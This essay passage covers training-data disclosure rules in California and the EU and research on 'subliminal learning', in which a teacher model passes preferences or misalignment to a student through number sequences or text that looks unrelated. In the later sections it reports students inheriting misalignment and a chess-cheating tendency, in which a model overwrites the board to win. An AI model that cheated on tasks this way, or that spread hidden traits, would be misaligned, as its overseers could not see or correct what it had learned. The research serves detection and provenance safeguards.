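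The law is in force, but Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging it, arguing that it compels speech, is too vague, and forces developers to give up trade secrets. California calls the summaries factual information about a product. In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the judge found only that xAI had not met the standard for emergency relief, and did not settle whether the law is constitutional. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeals court heard arguments on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28. The law sets no penalties, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition statute.

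xAI's complaint about trade secrets has some force, since even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. It has less force against the twelfth topic, because a bare yes about synthetic data gives nothing away. It would matter more if California tried to extend the law to seed data, and according to Lawfare, the appeal may shape how courts treat other AI transparency laws too.

### What the European template adds

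The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training content on an official form. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form as a "common minimal baseline".

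In the form's section on synthetic data, providers must state whether they or anyone acting for them used AI to generate data to train the model. If so, they must list the kinds of data (text, images and so on) and the general-purpose models on the market that they used to generate it. They must also give information about any other models they used, including their own unreleased ones.

Naming the generator improves on California's approach, because an owner can look up the generator's own summary and work backwards. But the form doesn't require the provider to disclose what it fed into the generator. If a developer had a model rewrite a newspaper's archive, the owner would learn the model's name but nothing about the archive, unless the developer listed the original articles elsewhere on the form as scraped or licensed content. Kapania and colleagues note that a November 2024 draft of the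 EU's separate code of practice recommended documenting the methods of generation as well as the models' names. Requiring providers to publish those methods would have come closer to revealing such a rewrite.

The duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since August 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since counted 80 and reports vague and incomplete answers. It also reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating whether companies comply and that those that do not could be fined.

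### One company's two disclosures

OpenAI has published both documents, so we can compare how much one company discloses in response to each set of questions. Its Californian disclosure, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, covers all its systems in a few paragraphs. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is the completed European form for a single model.

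| Question | Californian disclosure | European summary |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI use synthetic data? | Yes | Yes: text, images, video and audio |
| Which models generated it? | Not stated | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and third-party models |
| What was it for? | Not stated | Filling gaps where data is scarce, in areas such as coding, reasoning and safety |
| How much was there? | Not stated | Not stated |
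| What did the generators receive as source material? | Not stated | Not stated |
| On what terms could OpenAI use that material? | Not stated | Not stated |

Goodwin (2026) compared OpenAI's Californian disclosure with Anthropic's, which is longer and more structured, and found that neither company identifies specific datasets. The blanks in the table are mostly due to how the questions are written, but the unnamed third-party models are an exception. OpenAI calls them specialised, but if any was a general-purpose model on the market, the form would seem to require its name.

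An owner can trace the named models a short way back. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) names GPT-5.4 as one of its generators, along with unnamed others. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) names GPT-5, the "o-series" and the GPT-4 family. The trail can end for now at the o-series and GPT-4 models, because the AI Act gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, GPT-5 gets no extension because OpenAI released it days after the rules took effect. The trail can also end sooner. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, one version of GPT-5.6 had a summary and another did not, and the entry for GPT-6 Astra does not say which version OpenAI used.

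The form also has a field for a model's dependencies, where OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model. That answers the form's question accurately, but at least three earlier models wrote some of Astra's training data, and each was trained on its own mixture of scraped pages, partners' archives and users' conversations. A ChatGPT user who opts out of training today keeps new conversations out of later collections, but GPT-5.5 may already have learned from the old ones and passed on some of what it learned.

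### Terms on a model's output

Generated text can also be subject to terms set by the company whose model produced it. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) counts datasets made with "synthetic distilled data" among the company's proprietary data. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The quoted phrase does not identify whose model was the teacher, which matters because many providers restrict distillation from their models.

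OpenAI's terms give users whatever rights it has in the output but forbid them to use it to develop competing models. Meta's terms for Llama 3.1 are less restrictive. Developers may train other models on its output, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama". This naming rule is a limited provenance requirement, and one of the few that remain visible after a new model has been trained on the data.

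OpenAI tried to rely on its terms in January 2025, when it told the *Financial Times* it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied in September 2025, in material published with its paper in *Nature*. It said it had trained its base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI. But it also said that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its model might have learned from them indirectly.

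Both accounts could be true, and the second shows the weakness of protecting output by contract. Someone who posts ChatGPT's answers on a forum has agreed to OpenAI's terms, but a developer who later scrapes the forum may never have agreed to any terms. Copyright is unlikely to protect the answers either, since American law requires a human author.

Critics found it ironic that OpenAI, which had scraped writers' work, objected to the unapproved use of text. OpenAI's complaint relies on a contract with its customers, while most of those writers had no contract with it and must rely on copyright. A provider can also check its own logs to see which accounts requested millions of answers, without having to infer anything from a model's losses. Writers whose articles are on the open web rarely have comparable evidence.

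### A lineage record for one dataset

A *lineage record* is a written account of a dataset's provenance that travels with the data. Suppose the hospital has letters about its 1,000 patients with blood disorders, and two of the patients later withdraw. It has an open model, running on its own computers, rewrite the remaining letters and replace any rare detail that could single somebody out. The record might look like this, with invented entries throughout:

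| Item | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Synthetic haematology letters, version 2, May 2026. 998 letters, with a digital fingerprint of the file | Everyone |
| Source data | One letter per patient, 2015 to 2024, from one hospital | Everyone |
| Terms from the source | Research into blood diseases only (consent form). No use in insurance pricing (hospital's promise) | Everyone |
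| Generator | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters, with no further training | Everyone |
| Terms from the generator | A distributed model trained on these letters must have a name beginning with "Llama" | Everyone |
| Method | Full text of the rewriting instruction, software version and random settings | Everyone |
| Link to the source | A list matching each synthetic letter to a numbered original | Hospital and regulator |
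| Tests | Membership attack by an outside team: AUC 0.51 for all patients, 0.56 for the 20 most unusual | Everyone |
| Known losses | Unsuitable for research on porphyria and other rare disorders | Everyone |
| Changes | Two patients withdrew after version 1, and the hospital removed their letters | Everyone |
| Recipients | Names and dates. Each must pass this record on and replace old versions within 60 days | Hospital and regulator |

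The source and method entries are the ones missing from the Californian and European disclosures. They would also have made detection far easier. Li and colleagues needed an elaborate search because the owner did not know how the developer had rewritten her text. An auditor with the instruction and the settings could run the same model on 50 of the original letters and compare the results with the published file.

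A developer who wanted to hide a source would leave it out of the record or invent another. The same check can help an auditor detect that lie, because the named source would not produce the letters. The check works only if the developer has kept the originals and has to hand them over, which neither the Californian summary nor the European form requires.

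## Traits passed from one model to another through generated data

A lineage record names the model that wrote a dataset so that an auditor can trace the texts behind it. Recording the model's name also matters because a model can pass its traits to another model through the data it generates. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported that a language model can acquire another model's preference for owls by training only on lists of numbers that the other model wrote.

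A model's output may pass on a *disposition*, a tendency to behave in a certain way, to another model trained on it. Examples include naming owls as a favourite animal or refusing to help with a weapon. Because the source is a model, there is no patient to protect or consent form to respect.

### Owls in a list of numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in order to find its limits. It works like this:

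1. The researchers instruct a model to love a certain animal. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short sequences, such as "378, 232, 489", with more random numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on these answers, without the instruction. This copy is the student.
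5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when training and testing both used Qwen's standard opening instruction, and in 97.9% when both used one that called the model ChatGPT. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen for only four animals.

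*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes earlier attempts to find an ordinary explanation for how a trait passes between models through model-generated numbers. Researchers asked other language models to find the trait in the numbers, and they showed the numbers to a model as examples instead of training it on them. Neither method revealed the trait. Shuffling the numbers largely destroyed the effect, and numbers from GPT-4.1 did not pass the preference on to a Qwen model.

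Besides teachers with a harmless fondness for owls, Cloud and colleagues tested *misaligned* teachers, which give harmful answers against their developers' wishes. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that students trained on these teachers' numbers, code or written-out reasoning also became misaligned.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific kind of misconduct. A model played chess against a program that it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. A *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it runs, made the teacher try to cheat in every game. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training and at most 7.3%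 for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers. However, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which contain more information than a downloaded list of numbers.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights and that one small training step gives the teacher a trait. If the student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's output, on any material, that step cannot move the student away from the teacher, and in general it moves the student closer, including in the trait.

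A model with only two weights, *u* and *v*, shows why. Both start at 0. The model's liking for owls is 2*u* + *v*, and its number output is *u*. Training the teacher to like owls raises *u* to 0.2 and *v* to 0.1, so its liking for owls becomes 0.5 and its number output becomes 0.2. The student is trained only to match the number output, which raises its *u* to 0.2. Its liking for owls therefore rises to 0.4, although its training data contained nothing about owls. If the student were a different model, whose liking for owls was *v* − 2*u*, the same training would lower that liking to −0.4.

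The general argument is nearly as short. Let *t* be the change in the teacher's weights, *s* the change in the student's, *η* the size of the student's step, and *J* a table of how much each output changes with each weight. A student that reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's moves by *s* = *ηJ*ᵀ*Jt*, so

*s* · *t* = *η*|*Jt*|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, whatever the topic of the prompts used to compute *J*. Since *t* is the direction that strengthened the trait in the teacher, a student that moves along *t* gains some of the trait.

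Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that "any data generated by a trait-carrying teacher will carry the trait". The theorem does not prove this. It allows the student's movement toward the teacher to be zero, does not specify the size of that movement, and covers only a single small training step, whereas real training takes thousands.

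Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied how a trait passes from one model to another over many training steps. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three spare outputs with no meaning. The student, which had the same starting weights, learned only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, where guessing would give 10%. About 78% of the student's steps pointed towards digit recognition, though only very slightly. When the researchers removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%.

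The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but a teacher that follows an instruction to love owls has the same weights as the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) help explain this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that such an instruction acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector during training. Cancelling the learned vector removed more than half of the student's acquired preference. For four of the 16 animals they tried, steering never made the model name the animal, and none of those four preferences transferred.

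### Whether one training method explains the effect

Many developers fine-tune with *LoRA*, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The add-on's *rank* sets how many independent directions of change it allows. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of this method. With Qwen's standard instruction, wolves came up in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full training in three models.

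Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, repeated the comparison on the same Qwen model and found two other causes. Earlier researchers had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps, and had trained on only about 10,000 examples. With a suitable learning rate and 250,000 examples, the trait transferred at every rank, and full training came close as the data grew towards a million examples. Forty passes over 10,000 examples transferred the trait less well than two passes over 25,800.

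Two other groups also found the effect without LoRA. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found it with a steered teacher, and Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it in Pythia-160M, a small model. Nief and colleagues were right about the conditions they tested, but "artifact" is too strong a word for the effect. The correction is unwelcome for developers because 10,000 examples is a small amount of data for training on another model's output.

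Their other finding still holds. At rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction showed a 50.4% preference for wolves, which fell to 12.9% when they tested it without that instruction. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* also calls the effect very brittle and says that no method yet reliably predicts which traits a training run will pass on.

### Different models and resampled numbers

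Hadley and Gultepe hold that teacher and student must share their starting weights for a trait to pass between them. Tang and colleagues tested this with families of small models that differ in one respect at a time. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did.

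| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different model family | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has more such students than chance would produce, so transfer does not require shared starting weights, though they still matter a great deal. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed training long enough to damage the student's general ability. These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives a condition under which transfer should occur but does not rule it out under other conditions.

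Tang and colleagues also repeated the experiment at 15 points during these models' pretraining. Transfer was weak at first, then rose sharply at a point that varied between models. The early teachers already strongly preferred the animal, so a lack of preference does not explain the weak early transfer. When the researchers paired early and late versions, transfer was strong only if both the teacher and the student were late versions. The theorem applies equally at every stage, so it is little help in predicting how strong transfer will be. In a second set of experiments, where students learned from the teacher's probabilities, transfer appeared much earlier in pretraining.

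Findings conflict most on what in the numbers carries the preference. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. They then built new sequences by drawing every number at random from those counts, which made the order of the numbers and their relation to the prompt meaningless. In Pythia-160M, these sequences kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer. But in GPT-4.1 nano, shuffling the numbers had nearly removed the effect, even though shuffling also keeps the counts.

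Both results can be right, because the models differ. In four models from the OLMo family, the resampled sequences kept only 5% to 36%. The preference may depend mostly on how often each number appears in some models and mostly on how the numbers are arranged in others. A developer therefore cannot assume that scrambling a dataset makes it safe.

### A neighbouring trait

The student may also acquire a trait close to the teacher's instead of the same one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) made each teacher favour one of 30 colours, animals or cities, then measured how much training raised the probability of each of the 30 as the student's answer. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. Training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".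 In one run with a teacher that favoured vermilion, training multiplied the probability of "red" by more than 50,000 and that of "vermilion" by about 1.2.

Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student and found that trait transfer increased, by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Meta's Llama. They conclude that accidental, meaningless links inside the model connect a teacher's preferred animal to the numbers it writes, and that a teacher that prefers tigers and one that prefers lions need not write similar numbers. This explanation does not fit easily with Zhao and Zhong's finding that teachers whose traits transfer to each other tend to shift their numbers in similar ways.

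The two accounts are compatible if a model represents related ideas by similar patterns of internal activity. The link between green and the number 47 would then be accidental, but emerald would also be linked to 47. Under either account, a test for the teacher's exact trait can miss what the student learned.

More complicated traits transfer less completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained only on numbers and the teacher's probabilities, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Even a skill can pass through unrelated text. After a student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to ordinary questions, its letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%.

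### Values that a reader can see

Most of what one model learns from another is visible in the training data. If the data includes a teacher model's refusals to explain how to make a nerve agent, the student learns to refuse. This is *open inheritance*, because a reviewer can find the refusals, count them and decide whether to keep them. In *hidden inheritance*, as with the owls, the data contains nothing that a reader could recognise as related to the trait.

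Askin and colleagues studied open and hidden transfer using the same material. It covered three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks, including giving advice and summarising. In the open case, they trained models on plainly harmful answers. In the hidden case, they trained a teacher model on harmful answers, then had it teach a student model using harmless prompts. In both cases, misalignment spread well beyond the original subject. It spread most strongly to prompts with the same task, so a model trained on bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries.

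Reading the data therefore does not always reveal what a model will learn from it, even when the harmful content is visible. A reviewer who sees bad medical advice knows that something is wrong, but may not expect a model trained on it to give bad answers about money too. The problem is easier to fix than to diagnose, since further training on good answers from almost any subject and task brought misaligned behaviour close to zero.

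*Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports passing positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City or Stalin between different model families through answers that looked normal. The answers were in ordinary language, so they probably still contained faint associations with the subject. Training on the pro-Stalin text sometimes produced a fondness for Lenin instead. Such associations can cross between families because different models learn similar meanings from human writing, whereas accidental links to numbers are mostly specific to one model.

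### Copying a refusal and keeping a promise

A model's value commitments cover its trained dispositions and its developer's promises, and generated data can pass on the first without the second.

Suppose the developer of a medical chatbot has promised patients' groups that the chatbot will never help insurers guess a person's diagnosis, and has trained it to refuse. Another company trains its own model on the chatbot's answers, including the refusals, and the new model also refuses insurers. But this company has made no promise to the patients' groups, so they could not hold it to one if an insurer paid it to train the refusals away.

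A disposition is a fact about how a model behaves, so anyone can test for it by questioning the model. A promise is a relation between people, and establishing one requires finding out who made it, to whom, and what it covers, which questioning the model can't settle. The first developer therefore stays bound even if its chatbot stops refusing, and the second company isn't bound even if its model refuses every time.

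When a second company trains a new model on a chatbot's answers, whether this evades a promise made by the chatbot's developer depends on the promise's scope. If the promise covered only the developer's own chatbot, it doesn't extend to the new model, and no duty has been lost. But if the developer trained the chatbot on patients' records and promised that nothing built from them would serve insurers, the reason for that promise applies to the new model too, even if the second company never heard of it. The developer could have passed the promise on through the terms for using the chatbot's answers. OpenAI's ban on training competing models and Meta's naming rule for Llama show that developers can attach conditions to output, though those two conditions protect the developer and not a third party.

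What a model does usually matters more to patients than what anyone promised. A model that refuses without a promise protects them better than one that complies despite a promise. But the promise matters when someone has a reason to change the model. It also matters because copies are imperfect, as the French-speaking students were, and only a company with a duty has to notice when its copy falls short of the original.

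The second company can make its own promise, for instance by advertising that its model refuses insurers, and it would then be answerable for that statement. If its model inherits a harmful disposition, the company cannot excuse itself by blaming the teacher model, because its own product causes the harm.

### Filtering by content

Filtering objectionable passages out of training data works on traits that are visible in the text, within the limits that Askin and colleagues found. It cannot remove a preference for owls passed on through lists of numbers, because nothing in the numbers refers to owls. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that hidden traits can persist in faithful paraphrases, and even in text that contradicts the trait. Askin and colleagues mention a similar failure in a more realistic setting, where developers removed the episodes in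 which a model had cheated on its tasks and still ended up with a misaligned model.

Hadley and Gultepe, on the other hand, cite an experiment in which paraphrasing destroyed the signal. The results probably differ because a biased model leaves its own traits in whatever it rewrites, while an unbiased one may remove the traits already in the text. A hospital that has a language model rewrite its letters to protect patients should therefore expect traces of that model in the rewritten letters.

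A developer can remove the signal precisely if they know what to look for. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) examined number sequences from a Qwen model instructed to respond maliciously and found that five tokens per sequence accounted for about 71% of the difference that the instruction made. A developer could leave such tokens out of training. But finding them requires comparing the malicious instruction with a neutral one, so this method doesn't work when the trait is unknown.

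### Recording the author

Egan and colleagues search for an unknown trait by fine-tuning the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and comparing how the weights change. Skills such as coding vary in strength across the datasets, but the trait changes the weights in much the same way each time. Their program finds the most consistent direction of change and exaggerates it until the model starts, for example, bringing up owls in unrelated answers.

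They have tested the method only on animal preferences, and they describe it as a screening tool because the program always returns some direction, whether or not a trait exists. It also needs several datasets that the developer knows came from the same teacher, so a developer who has pooled text from a dozen unnamed models cannot use it.

This kind of safety check therefore requires a record of which model generated the data, which is also a courtesy to whoever owns the source. The model's name is not enough. In the owl experiment, the same model generates both the owl-lover's numbers and the ordinary ones, and only the instruction differs. The EU's form asks for the generator's name, so the answer would be the same for both datasets. A useful record would also include the teacher's exact version, its instructions, any steering, and its base model, since the danger is greatest for a student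 built on the same base model.

It would also have to go back more than one model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed traits down chains of models, each trained on the output of the one before, and found that a trait which reaches the first student fades only slowly afterwards. OpenAI's summaries describe such a chain. They don't suggest that a harmful trait has passed along it, but someone who later found one in an early model would need a record of the chain to know which other models to test.

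A teacher model can pass traits to a student model even when the student writes the training text. In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates the text and the teacher only scores each token. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment passed to the student more strongly this way than when the student trained on text the teacher had written. A provenance record that listed only who wrote the data would therefore omit the teacher.
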